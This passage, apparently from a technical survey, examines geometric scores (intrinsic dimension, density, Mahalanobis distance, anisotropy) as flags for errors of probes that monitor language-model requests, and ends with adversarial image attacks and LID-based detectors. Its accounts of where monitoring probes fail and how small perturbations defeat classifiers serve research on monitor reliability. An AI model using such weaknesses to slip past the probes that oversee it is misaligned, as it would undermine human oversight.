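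The number of entries per vector was the same in every layer, and the average cosine similarity between prompts hardly changed, so neither could explain the rise in the estimates. The vectors did get longer as the neighbour distances grew, but uniform scaling does not affect the estimates, so the shape of the cloud of vectors must change as well as its size. In convolutional networks, the estimates also rise at first, even though the vectors mostly get shorter from layer to layer.

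Their proposed explanation is a change in how evenly the variance is spread over directions. They subtract the mean representation, find the variance along each principal direction and divide by the total, which gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1. The von Neumann entropy, a form of spectral entropy, is then

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The entropy is zero if all the variance lies in one direction and ln m if it is spread equally over m directions. It rises and falls across layers much as the dimension estimates do, in the three language models as well as in convolutional networks and vision transformers. Schulte and Rügamer therefore recommend interpreting the layer profile as a change in how the variance is spread.

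An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues shows the limits of this interpretation. They generated artificial data from a Gaussian distribution with the same variances and covariances as the last hidden layer of a VGG-16 network. These data necessarily had the same spectral entropy as the real representations, but their estimated dimension was about a hundred times higher. So entropy can follow a similar pattern to the dimension estimates across layers without determining their values. Covariances don't capture curvature or clustering, both of which affect distances between neighbours. Entropy also has only one value per layer, so it cannot replace a local estimate in a flag.

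### Whether prediction needs the true dimension

The proof shows that a rising estimate can't mean that the true dimension is rising. The estimate may still be meaningful, because the proof concerns the limit as the radius goes to zero, while every estimate uses neighbours at some distance. An appendix to *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) attributes the rising estimates to finite samples and notes that stretching one coordinate by a large factor lowers the measured dimension to one. A layer that undoes such a stretch would raise the measured dimension again.

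Suppose 1,000 points evenly fill a strip 100,000 units long and 1 unit wide. Neighbours are about 100 units apart along the strip, so the width hardly affects any distance and the estimated dimension is about 1. If a layer divides the long coordinate by 100,000, the points fill a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The layer is Lipschitz with L = 1, and the true dimension is 2 before and after. The higher estimate still reflects a real change in the representation, because width had almost no influence on which points were neighbours before the layer and has as much as length after it.

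A statistic like this can predict things without being the true dimension, as last-layer estimates do when they correlate with test error at 0.94. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) likewise reports a strong correspondence between a layer's estimated dimension and how well its representations predict people's brain responses to language. Both results concern whole networks or layers, but a flag does not need the true dimension either. Its score has to rank a tool's errors above its correct outputs, which researchers can test directly. Unlike the Lipschitz proof, which compares successive layers, a flag compares requests within one layer.

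Without a true dimension to estimate, what the score measures depends partly on the neighbourhood size and reference set. If the estimate approximated a fixed property of each point, different choices of these should give roughly the same answer, and a developer could hope to carry a threshold from one setting to another. There is also no theoretical reason to expect a high score where a probe fails, so only tests on the probe can justify using the score as a flag.

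### Neighbourhoods without a single dimension

Even at a finite scale, the estimators assume that the number of neighbours grows at one rate throughout the neighbourhood. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests this on token embeddings, the fixed vectors a model assigns to its vocabulary entries before processing any context. The manifold hypothesis holds that data lie near a smooth surface with few dimensions. On such a surface, the log of the number of tokens within radius r, plotted against log r, is a straight line for small r, with a slope equal to the dimension. The test rejects the hypothesis at a token if the slope changes with r at a significance threshold of 0.001. A second test rejects it only if the slope increases, because the slope would decrease with r if the surface had some thickness in extra directions.

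All four models (GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B) had tokens that failed the first test, and all but Pythia had tokens that failed the second. A failure means that the embeddings near that token either do not form a smooth surface or curve sharply. In GPT-2, the points around the token "#" fit a single slope of about 53. Around "$", the slope changes at radii of 3.8 and 4.0, but the changes are too weak to pass the strict threshold. An estimate from a neighbourhood that spans such a change mixes several slopes and does not match any of them.

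Robinson and colleagues predict that a prompt containing an irregular token will produce less stable responses than an equivalent prompt without one. They derive this from a theorem about generic transformers, which applies when the embeddings have a low enough dimension compared with the number of entries in each vector. If they are right, a list of irregular tokens could serve as a crude warning. But Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies and quite different irregularities, so developers would need a separate list for each model. Probes also usually read layers after the embedding, where a token's vector depends on its context.

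### Clusters of the same word

In those later layers, a neighbourhood can mix different structures because the data form clusters. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) cut Wikipedia passages so that each ended in a chosen noun, and recorded the last-token vectors. Each dataset had N = 10,000 passages and n different nouns, with n between 1 and 10,000, so each noun had m = N/n passages. They ran Gride on the distances to the k-th and (k/2)-th neighbours, with k between 16 and 512.

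Passages ending in the same word cluster together. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the main model Osman and colleagues tested, nearly all of a vector's m − 1 nearest neighbours ended in the same word. When k is smaller than m, both of the neighbours that Gride uses can come from that cluster, and the estimate describes how context changes the vector of one word. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. In what they call the global regime, k/2 is at least m, so both neighbours must end in other words, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged. The change begins at n = N/k, or about 78 nouns when k is 128. They found it at the predicted point in all eight models tested, which had 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and the maximum-likelihood estimator gave the same result.

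Whether the estimates are local or global can reverse a comparison between word classes. At k = 128, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. But the sample had about 4 passages for each of more than 2,600 nouns and about 230 for each of roughly 43 prepositions, so the noun estimate was mostly global and the preposition estimate mostly local. With 25 words of each kind and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

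The rise in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so the choice of vocabulary does not explain it. Datasets at the transition had a second, sharper peak in the last layers, where clusters of the same word begin to break up. Osman and colleagues attribute that peak to the change of regime.

A flag can have the same problem if similar requests cluster as these passages do. Suppose k is 100 and the company's reference set contains 400 requests for help with Python and 30 about tax. All the neighbours of a new Python request may be other Python requests, so its estimate describes the variation among them, but at least 70 neighbours of a new tax request must be about something else. The company would be applying one threshold to two different measurements, and adding more tax requests to the reference set could change the tax request's score even if the model and the request stayed the same.

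### Length, genre and syntax

In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) measured how much the dimension estimate for a text depends on its linguistic features. They drew 2,000 English excerpts of up to 100 tokens from the Pile, a large training corpus, and estimated the dimension at each excerpt's last-token vector from its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 other excerpts. Their main estimator was expected simplex skewness, the method based on the shapes that nearby points form. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the estimate from 46 features such as length, word frequency, sentence structure and the shares of nouns and pronouns.

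The table gives R², the share of the variation between held-out excerpts that the features predict. The last column gives R² for the same test at the intermediate layer with the maximum-likelihood estimator.

| Model | Early layer | Intermediate layer | Late layer | Intermediate layer, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
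| Apertus-8B | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

At the intermediate layers, these features account for about half of the variation in the main estimate and a quarter of the variation in the maximum-likelihood estimate. Random error probably accounts for little of the rest. With 1,000 neighbours, it should be about 3% if the estimator's assumptions hold, but the maximum-likelihood estimates for Pythia's intermediate layer had a standard deviation across excerpts of more than half their mean.

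In the early layers, the number of words was the best predictor of the dimension estimate in all three models, and longer excerpts had higher estimates. In the intermediate layers, excerpts with many common nouns and long words had lower estimates, while in two of the models those with many pronouns and grammatical subjects had higher ones. Technical writing therefore tends to have low estimates, and informal or narrative writing high ones. At Pythia's intermediate layer, where the mean was 108, the estimate was 44 for the title of a pharmacology paper and 199 for a casual remark about rediscovering a love of bismuth. Removing sentence count, word count, sentence length and word length from the features only lowered R² from 0.51 to 0.48 at that layer, so length was not the main cause.

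The estimates also correlated with perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text. The rank correlations at the intermediate layers were 0.37 for Pythia, 0.49 for Qwen and 0.16 for Apertus. Some of what a geometric score detects may therefore be measurable from the model's output probabilities, without a reference set.

These are correlations, and the features overlap with topic and genre, so the results do not show which property of a text changes the geometry. The neighbourhoods were also large, about 7% of the reference set. With 10 neighbours, R² at Pythia's intermediate layer was only 0.17. The estimates are much noisier with so few neighbours, but wide neighbourhoods may also capture genre more than narrow ones do.

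A reliability flag based on dimension estimates may respond to style. If the company flags the requests with the highest estimates, it may mostly flag chatty messages about people and events, whether or not the probe has judged them correctly, and pass terse technical requests that the probe gets wrong. The flag could still look good on a benchmark whose false answers are longer or more conversational than its true ones, because the estimate can separate them without detecting anything about truth. If the probe does make more errors on informal text, the flag will find some of them, but a simple classifier for informal text might do as well with less computation.

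A developer can check for this by predicting the probe's errors from length, simple grammatical features and perplexity, then adding the dimension estimate and measuring how much the predictions improve on held-out requests. A simpler check is to compare right and wrong outputs of similar length and genre. Domenichelli and colleagues studied texts, not tool errors, so their results show which features to control for, but not how much of a flag's performance would remain after controlling for them.

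## Measuring density and anisotropy

Unlike dimension estimates, density and distance scores depend on the size of the distances to the reference data. Developers use them to predict a classifier's errors and to trigger alarms in monitors. But these scores usually also depend on how the coordinates are scaled. Stretching one coordinate can change which reference points are nearest to a request, even though a linear probe can give the same verdicts before and after. In transformers, a few coordinates often have far larger values than the rest, so raw distances may depend almost entirely on those few.

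### Distances to neighbours

The simplest density score is rₖ(x), the distance from a representation x to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. With n reference points in a region of dimension d, it corresponds to a density of about

k / (n·V·rₖᵈ),

where V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. In 20 dimensions, a distance 10% larger means a density about 6.7 times lower. For a fixed k, ranking requests by rₖ is the same as ranking them by density only if d is the same everywhere. The score also assumes that a given distance means the same thing in every part of the space.

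That assumption fails when some topics are more varied than others. The local outlier factor, which Markus Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares a point's density with that of its neighbours. It starts from a distance with a lower limit,

reach(x, o) = max(rₖ(o), ‖x − o‖),

which prevents nearly identical points from producing enormous densities. The local density at x is ρ(x) = k / Σ reach(x, o), summed over its k neighbours o, and the score is

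LOF(x) = (1/k)·Σ ρ(o)/ρ(x).

A value near 1 means that x is about as isolated as its neighbours are.

Suppose that Python requests are about 0.2 from their 20 nearest neighbours, and tax requests about 1.0 from theirs. A new tax request 1.0 from its neighbours has an outlier factor of 1. A new request 0.8 from its 20 nearest Python requests has a factor of 4, although its k-th-neighbour distance is smaller than the tax request's. The better score for flagging errors depends on why the probe fails. If it fails on topics with little training data, the outlier factor removes the difference in density that would have predicted the errors. Like a dimension estimate, the outlier factor also needs k to be smaller than the number of points in the smallest cluster.

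Kernel density estimation replaces the k neighbours with a weighted sum over the whole reference set:

p(x) = (1/n)·Σ (2πh²)^(−D/2)·exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²),

where D is the number of entries in each vector and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. For request A from the earlier example, whose five neighbours are between 0.80 and 1.00 away, a bandwidth of 0.1 gives the nearest neighbour 99.9% of the total weight of the five. With a bandwidth of 1, the fifth neighbour counts 84% as much as the first. A single bandwidth can therefore turn the score into a nearest-neighbour distance in sparse regions and into something close to an average distance in dense ones. Developers usually choose h by checking which value gives the highest density to held-out data.

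### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance needs no neighbours. It summarises the reference set by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair:

M(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Suppose a two-dimensional cloud of points is centred on the origin, with variance 100 along the first axis, variance 1 along the second and no correlation. The point (10, 0) has Mahalanobis distance M = √(100/100) = 1, and the point (0, 5) has M = √(25/1) = 5. The first point is twice as far from the centre in Euclidean distance, but it is one standard deviation out, while the second is five. If the cloud is Gaussian, about 61% of its points have M above 1, and only about 4 in a million have M above 5.

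Ranking points by Mahalanobis distance assumes that the reference data form one roughly elliptical cloud. If they form separate clusters, the mean may lie in an empty region, but a point at the mean still gets a distance of zero.

Plain Mahalanobis distance also has a problem in high dimensions, where it detects small displacements in many directions much better than a large one in a single direction. For Gaussian data with 4,096 coordinates, the squared distance averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. A request five standard deviations from the mean in one direction and ordinary in the rest has a squared distance only about 24 higher than average, well within the normal variation.

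The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate, since it has about 8.4 million distinct entries for vectors of this length. The 450 prompts used to train the probe in the running example vary in at most 449 directions, so their covariance matrix has zero variance in at least 3,647 directions and cannot be inverted. The estimate can still be poor when there are more points than coordinates. With 8,192 reference vectors from a Gaussian cloud whose true variances are all equal, the estimated variances would range from about 0.09 to 2.9 times the true value, and the distance would give too much weight to directions whose variance was underestimated.

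The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces Σ with Σ + ζI, where I is the identity matrix and ζ is a small positive number. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) describes this method and an alternative: developers who have a larger sample from the same source can take a weighted average of its covariance matrix and Σ. Shrinkage makes the matrix invertible, but in a direction where the reference set has no variance, ζ alone determines the score. Moving a request by 1 in such a direction adds 100 to its squared distance if ζ is 0.01, but only 1 if ζ is 1.

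### Distances that use the labels

When the reference data have labels, a developer can measure the distance to each class separately. Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed this for image classifiers in 2018. The class-wise score is the smallest of the distances

M_c(x)² = (x − μ_c)ᵀ W⁻¹ (x − μ_c),

where μ_c is the mean of class c and W is the covariance within classes, which the method assumes to be the same for all of them. Jie Ren and colleagues then introduced a relative version in 2021, which subtracts the squared plain distance M₀(x)², computed from the mean and covariance of all the data without regard to class. The subtraction is meant to cancel directions that vary in the same way in every class.

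Suppose safe and unsafe requests are equally common, with means at (0, −3) and (0, 3), and each class has a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The overall mean is then the origin, and the overall variances are 100 and 10. All values in the table are squared distances.

| Request | Plain | Class-wise | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), halfway between the classes | 0 | 9 | 9 |
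| (0, 3), the mean of the unsafe class | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| (40, 3), unusual along the first axis | 16.9 | 16 | −0.9 |
| (0, 8), beyond the unsafe class | 6.4 | 25 | 18.6 |

The plain score rates the request halfway between the classes as the most typical, although a probe could not classify it with any confidence. The relative score is the same for (40, 3) and (0, 3), which is reasonable if the first axis is unrelated to harm.

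When a developer fits both distances to the same data for a probe with two classes, the overall covariance equals W plus a term for the difference between the class means. Everything in the subtraction then cancels except one linear combination of the coordinates, which is the score of linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier. A probe of this kind already returns that score, so the relative distance only gives a different way of reading it. The relative distance could add information if the developer computed M₀ from a broader collection of text.

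The table compares the scores for 10,000 reference vectors with 4,096 entries each. It leaves out the initial computation, which is largest for the local outlier factor. That score needs the density at every reference point, which means comparing all pairs of points and takes about 200 billion multiplications in total.

| Score | Main assumption | Numbers stored | Multiplications per request |
|---|---|---|---|
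| k-th-neighbour distance | Distances mean the same everywhere | 41 million | 41 million |
| Local outlier factor | k is smaller than any cluster | 41 million | 41 million |
| Kernel density | One bandwidth suits all regions | 41 million | 41 million |
| Mahalanobis, plain | One elliptical cloud | 17 million | 17 million |
| Mahalanobis, class-wise | One elliptical cloud per class, all the same shape | 17 million | 17 million |
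| Mahalanobis, relative | As class-wise, plus one overall cloud | 34 million | 34 million |

### Three measures of anisotropy

Mahalanobis distance differs from Euclidean distance only when variance differs across coordinates or the coordinates are correlated, so how much the two distances differ depends on how anisotropic the representations are. Researchers measure anisotropy in several ways, and the results can contradict one another.

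The most common measure of anisotropy is the mean cosine similarity between random pairs of representations, where the cosine similarity of x and y is x·y/(‖x‖‖y‖). In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) interprets a mean near 0 as isotropy and a mean near 1 as a sign that all the vectors lie in a narrow cone.

Another measure is the share of variance in the first principal component, the direction along which the data vary most. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D are the variances along the principal directions, the share is λ₁/Σλᵢ. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) computes it after subtracting the mean. Without that step, the first component may point from the origin towards the mean.

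Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, use all of the variances. They rescale the list of variances to have length √D, measure its distance from a list of D ones, and convert that distance to a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means equal variance in every direction. Their formula has several steps, but the algebra reduces to

IsoScore = (P − 1)/(D − 1), with P = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

P, the participation ratio, equals m when m directions share the variance equally and the others have none, so IsoScore is roughly the fraction of directions in use.

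| Cloud of points | Mean cosine | First component's share | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates, variances 1 and 1, centred on the origin | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| The same cloud centred on (20, 0) | above 0.99 | 50% | 1 |
| Variances 100 and 1, centred on the origin | 0 | 99% | 0.02 |
| 4,096 coordinates, one with variance 4,095 and the rest with 1, centred on the origin | 0 | 50% | 0.0007 |

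Mean cosine similarity mostly measures how far the cloud of points is from the origin relative to its width, and it can miss uneven variance completely. The first principal component's share of the variance and IsoScore both ignore the cloud's position. The first component's share doesn't depend on how many other directions exist or how evenly they divide the remaining variance. IsoScore squares the variances, so it falls steeply when a single one is large.

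Rudman and colleagues tested five measures against six properties that they derived from the definition of isotropy, such as being unaffected by the mean. IsoScore had all six properties, and mean cosine similarity had only one. Another of the five measures, an intrinsic dimension estimate, was 2.0 for two-dimensional Gaussian clouds with variance 1 along one axis and 1, 3 or 75 along the other. A dimension estimate can therefore stay constant while anisotropy changes greatly. These tests show which score matches the definition of isotropy, but they don't test whether a score is useful.

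The choice of measure has changed conclusions about real models. Ethayarajh found that mean cosine similarity generally rises in later layers, but Rudman and colleagues found IsoScores below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, with no significant fall from early to late layers. But IsoScore is too low in small samples, because estimated variances are more uneven than the true ones. Perfectly isotropic Gaussian data would score about 0.67 if the sample had only twice as many points as coordinates. Rudman and Eickhoff found the same bias in artificial data with 768 coordinates. They largely corrected it, even for samples of 700 points, by shrinking the sample's covariance matrix towards one computed from 75,000 points.

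### What rescaling does to neighbours and to probes

Centring subtracts the mean from every vector. It leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can change cosine similarities greatly. For example, the points (1, 20) and (−1, 20) have a cosine similarity of 0.995. If the mean is (0, 20), centring moves them to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their similarity becomes −1.

Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the cloud with variances 100 and 1, it moves (10, 0) to (1, 0) and leaves (0, 5) in place, so the nearer neighbour of a request at the origin changes from (0, 5) to the point now at (1, 0). But standardising works on one coordinate at a time. If we rotate the same cloud by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a variance of 50.5 and their covariance is 49.5. Standardising then divides both coordinates by the same number, which changes no neighbours.

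Whitening also handles the rotated cloud. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) uses the version z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), which gives every direction a variance of 1 and removes all correlations. Euclidean distance between whitened vectors equals Mahalanobis distance between the originals, so whitening has the same weakness of magnifying directions whose small variance may be only noise.

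Removing dominant directions is more drastic because it sets the components along the first few principal directions to zero. In the two-dimensional cloud, removing the first direction moves the point (10, 0) to the centre, and neighbours then depend only on the second coordinate.

| Operation | Euclidean neighbours | Cosine neighbours | Linear separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Unchanged | Can change | Preserved |
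| Standardising | Can change | Can change | Preserved |
| Whitening | Can change | Can change | Preserved |
| Removing dominant directions | Can change | Can change | Can be lost |

The last column follows from a short calculation. Centring, standardising and whitening all have the form z = A(x − m), where A is a matrix with an inverse, provided that no direction has zero variance. Since x = A⁻¹z + m, a probe's score is

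w·x + b = (A⁻ᵀw)·z + (w·m + b),

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹. This is a linear probe on z with different weights and a different offset, and it returns exactly the same score for every request. If a plane separates the safe requests from the unsafe ones before the transformation, another plane separates them afterwards. Removing directions has no inverse, so it can discard the direction that a probe needs.

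A probe retrained on the transformed vectors may still perform differently. Most training methods penalise large weights, and the transformation changes which weights are large, so training on only a few hundred examples may produce a different plane. Standardising can help for this reason, even though it adds no information.

If a developer whitens the representations and adjusts the probe's weights to match, the monitor behaves identically, but a reliability flag based on k-th-neighbour distance now picks out different requests. Mahalanobis distance stays the same if the developer estimates the covariance Σ without shrinkage, because the transformation A changes Σ to AΣAᵀ, which cancels its effect on the representations.

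### Narrow cones and rogue dimensions

The debate about anisotropy in language models began with measurements of cosine similarity. Ethayarajh ran sentences through ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 and compared the vectors of randomly chosen words. In GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, so almost any two words seemed nearly identical. Yet Ethayarajh also notes that linear probes on frozen representations from such models identify parts of speech almost as well as the best specialised systems.

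Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the high similarity to a few coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions. A cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they measured each coordinate's contribution by averaging its term over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of the mean similarity. In two layers of XLNet, another transformer, a single coordinate contributed over 99%. In XLNet's last layer, the coordinate with the largest contribution averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

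A coordinate that is large but nearly constant raises every similarity by about the same amount and barely affects which tokens are closest. To test whether rogue dimensions also affect the ranking, Timkey and van Schijndel removed them and recomputed the similarities. After they removed one coordinate from BERT's eleventh layer, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones, and the figure for XLNet's last layer was 2.8%. They reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance, so the problem extends to k-th-neighbour scores on raw vectors.

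These coordinates affect distances much more than they affect the models' predictions. Setting the dominant coordinates in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet to zero hardly changed predictions, although the gap between the two effects was smaller in BERT. The largest values often occurred at full stops or at the first token of the input. A density flag on raw last-token vectors could therefore depend heavily on whether a request ends with a full stop, which doesn't indicate whether the probe has misjudged the request.

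Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether several corrections made the similarities between words agree better with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked best and improved agreement in every layer except the early ones of BERT. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also vary greatly from token to token. Removing the top seven principal components generally helped, though not in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each value with its rank among the vector's entries improved agreement in every layer, but often by less than the other methods.

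After correction, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers did. Standardising is invertible, so the information must already have been in the later layers, but the raw similarities hid it. These results give a good reason to rescale before measuring distances, but because they concern similarity ratings, they don't show that rogue dimensions harm probes.

### Whether transformers are inherently anisotropic

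Earlier explanations attributed anisotropy to rare words, whose vectors are pushed in a common direction during training. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this with models that read characters or bytes and so have few or no rare tokens. All of these models had high mean cosine similarity in at least one layer. So did most transformers for speech and images, and every layer of every speech model had a mean of at least 0.2. Two image transformers were exceptions, as MiT was close to isotropic and ViT had low values throughout. Most convolutional networks were also close to isotropic.

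Godey and colleagues trace anisotropy to self-attention. A transformer computes how much one token draws on another by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. When they added the same offset to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block, these products moved further from zero and attention became sharper, meaning more concentrated on a few tokens. In checkpoints from BERT's training, the average query and the average key drifted along a shared line, in the same or opposite directions, as attention sharpened. They propose that training favours sharp attention and that the drift helps to produce it.

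*Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Anemily Machina and Robert Mercer, 2024) takes the opposite position. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite it for the finding that Pythia models are less anisotropic than other transformers. In their own measurements, however, Pythia was still much more anisotropic than Mamba, a state-space model that replaces attention with a running summary of fixed size. In Jamba2, which alternates between attention and Mamba layers, the first component's share of the variance rose after each attention layer and fell over the Mamba layers that followed. This is good evidence that attention promotes anisotropy in trained language models, but the exceptions among image transformers suggest that a model can use attention without becoming anisotropic.

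In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of anisotropy in training. For ten language models, they found the few directions along which representations varied most early in training, then measured how much of the gradient, the signal that updates the weights, lay along them. Early in training, these directions typically received far more of the gradient than other sets of the same size, often ten or more times as much. Removing them usually made the gradient more isotropic than removing the comparison set did. Both effects were generally weaker late in training.

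None of this research on causes tests a reading tool. Bernas and colleagues write that anisotropy complicates probing and cite Timkey and van Schijndel, among others, but Timkey and van Schijndel's main experiments concern similarity measures. Much of what Godey and colleagues measured may not matter to a probe, because the high cosine similarity in many of their models comes from a shared offset. Centring removes this offset, and a linear probe can absorb it into its bias term b.

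### Anisotropy and performance

Rudman and Eickhoff found that making representations more isotropic tended to lower performance, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks, with five random seeds for each setting, adding a term to the training objective that raises or lowers a version of IsoScore. Training towards less isotropy improved the average score in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, although most gains were below one point and the largest drop was 1.15 points. The method also had extra settings to tune, which may account for part of such small gains.

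An older method that penalises high cosine similarity moved the mean of the representations towards zero but did not make them more isotropic. With this method, the three models' isotropy scores were between 0.004 and 0.007 on the task for which the paper reports them. The performance gains that earlier work attributed to isotropy may therefore have come from centring.

*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) gives a mathematical argument that a high IsoScore is incompatible with tight clusters and with the objective of a linear classifier. Moving two classes apart adds variance along the line between them, as in the earlier example, where separating the class means raised the variance on the second axis from 1 to 10. For a single probe, though, the conflict is slight. Suppose all 4,096 coordinates have variance 1 within each class, and the two class means are six standard deviations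 apart. A linear probe then misclassifies only 0.13% of requests, yet the separation lowers the IsoScore from 1 to 0.98. An IsoScore close to zero must therefore come mainly from something other than the property that the probe detects.

Fine-tuning changes the network, so Rudman and Eickhoff's results do not show how well a probe can read a model that is already trained. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested this more directly by training probes to read facts, such as a person's occupation or a place's continent, from the representations of transformers and state-space models. They limited each probe to r directions by writing its weight matrix as the product of two thinner matrices. At the same r, probes on the two kinds of model had nearly equal accuracy in every layer, despite the large difference in anisotropy. Removing the top principal components also reduced accuracy by similar amounts in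 both, so the transformers' dominant direction did not hold an unusual share of the factual information.

These results are average accuracies on factual relations, from a small number of models. They are evidence against using the anisotropy of a layer or model to predict whether a probe will work there. They do not show which of a probe's outputs are wrong.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also found that local neighbourhoods were much alike in both kinds of model. They took 10,000 tokens, found each one's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in each model, and found that the neighbours overlapped heavily at matching depths. Pythia's overlap with Mamba was already high after about 4% of training, whereas the measures of anisotropy took until about 25% to settle. Only special linear transformations, such as rotations and uniform scaling, always leave the overlap unchanged. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz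 describe it as unaffected by linear transformations, but standardising can change a point's nearest neighbours.

The agreement between neighbourhoods is surprising given Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that a few coordinates controlled the similarities. This may be because the models differ, or because a few extreme tokens account for much of a transformer's anisotropy. If one token in 500 has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the rest have zero, that coordinate's variance is about 2,000. The other 499 tokens would have the same neighbours with or without the coordinate, but standardising would still divide every token's value in it by the standard deviation, about 45.

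A developer can find out which situation applies by taking pairs of neighbouring requests and computing how much each coordinate contributes to the squared distance between their vectors. If a few coordinates account for most of that distance, the developer should test the flag on the probe's errors with both raw and standardised vectors.

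## Detecting adversarial images with local intrinsic dimension

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. The change to an image can be too small for a person to notice, and the classifier may be highly confident in its wrong answer, so a geometric flag could be useful. In several experiments, detectors that use LID separated altered images from unaltered ones almost perfectly. But the results depend heavily on the attack (the procedure for altering images), and the main experiments excluded ordinary images that the classifier got wrong.

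### High dimension and vulnerability

An LID-based detector works only if attacks change the LID of the images they alter. Most of the theory instead concerns whether images are easier to attack when the LID around them is already high.

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, studied retrieval systems, which return the stored items closest to a query. They show that as the LID rises, an attacker needs a smaller change to alter the ranking. The reason follows from the definition of LID. If the share of the data within distance r of the query grows like rᵈ, the distances t and x to the neighbours ranked k_t and k_x roughly satisfy (t/x)ᵈ = k_t/k_x. To raise an item from rank k_x to rank k_t, the attacker has to move it from distance x to distance t. As a fraction of x, that movement is

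δ = 1 − (k_t/k_x)^(1/d),

or about ln(k_x/k_t)/d when d is large. Moving an item from 100th place to 10th takes 21% of its distance from the query in 10 dimensions, but only 4.5% in 50.

According to the original theorem, any movement larger than δ always succeeds. Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality neighborhood*, shows that this is wrong because the movement needed varies with the sample. For a large dataset, it follows the distribution of 1 − B^(1/d), where B is a random number from a beta distribution with parameters k_t and k_x − k_t. In the example, a movement of exactly δ succeeds about 46% of the time. Furon found that this distribution closely matched the results on six datasets of image and web-search vectors, four of which had a billion vectors each. The match was worse when a query probably had a few true matches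 or near-copies much closer than everything else.

These results concern movements of a representation, and Furon notes that there may be no image with exactly the representation the attacker wants. They also concern rankings, whereas most attacks target classifiers. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves a related result for small two-layer classifiers. These classifiers are more vulnerable to changes that push an input off the data surface when the data have far fewer dimensions than the input has coordinates, although their accuracy on ordinary data does not suffer. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* that researchers have rarely checked the assumptions behind such explanations on real data.

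### Why an attack might raise the estimate

Ma and colleagues, who introduced LID as a detector in 2018, argue that ordinary images lie near low-dimensional surfaces. An attack can change every pixel, so it will probably push the image slightly off its surface. The altered image's neighbours may then come from several surfaces, such as those of different classes, and together they span more dimensions than any one surface.

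The estimate can also rise without any mixing of surfaces, because it depends on how isolated an input is, as the earlier example of request A showed. Suppose an image lies on a flat d-dimensional surface and the attack moves its representation a distance h straight off it. A neighbour that was at distance r is now at √(r² + h²), and the LID at that distance is

d·(1 + h²/r²).

If h equals r, the LID doubles. The same small displacement has more effect where the reference data are dense, because the distances r to neighbours are smaller there.

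### The original detector

Ma and colleagues take a random batch of 100 ordinary images and make two copies of each, one attacked and one with random noise of the same size as the attack's change. They run all three versions through the classifier. At every layer, they find each version's nearest neighbours among the ordinary images in the batch and estimate its LID. The 12-layer CIFAR-10 classifier gives 26 estimates per image because they also count operations such as pooling and dropout as layers. They then train a logistic regression on these estimates to separate the attacked images from the ordinary and noisy ones. They include the noisy copies so that the detector doesn't flag every altered image.

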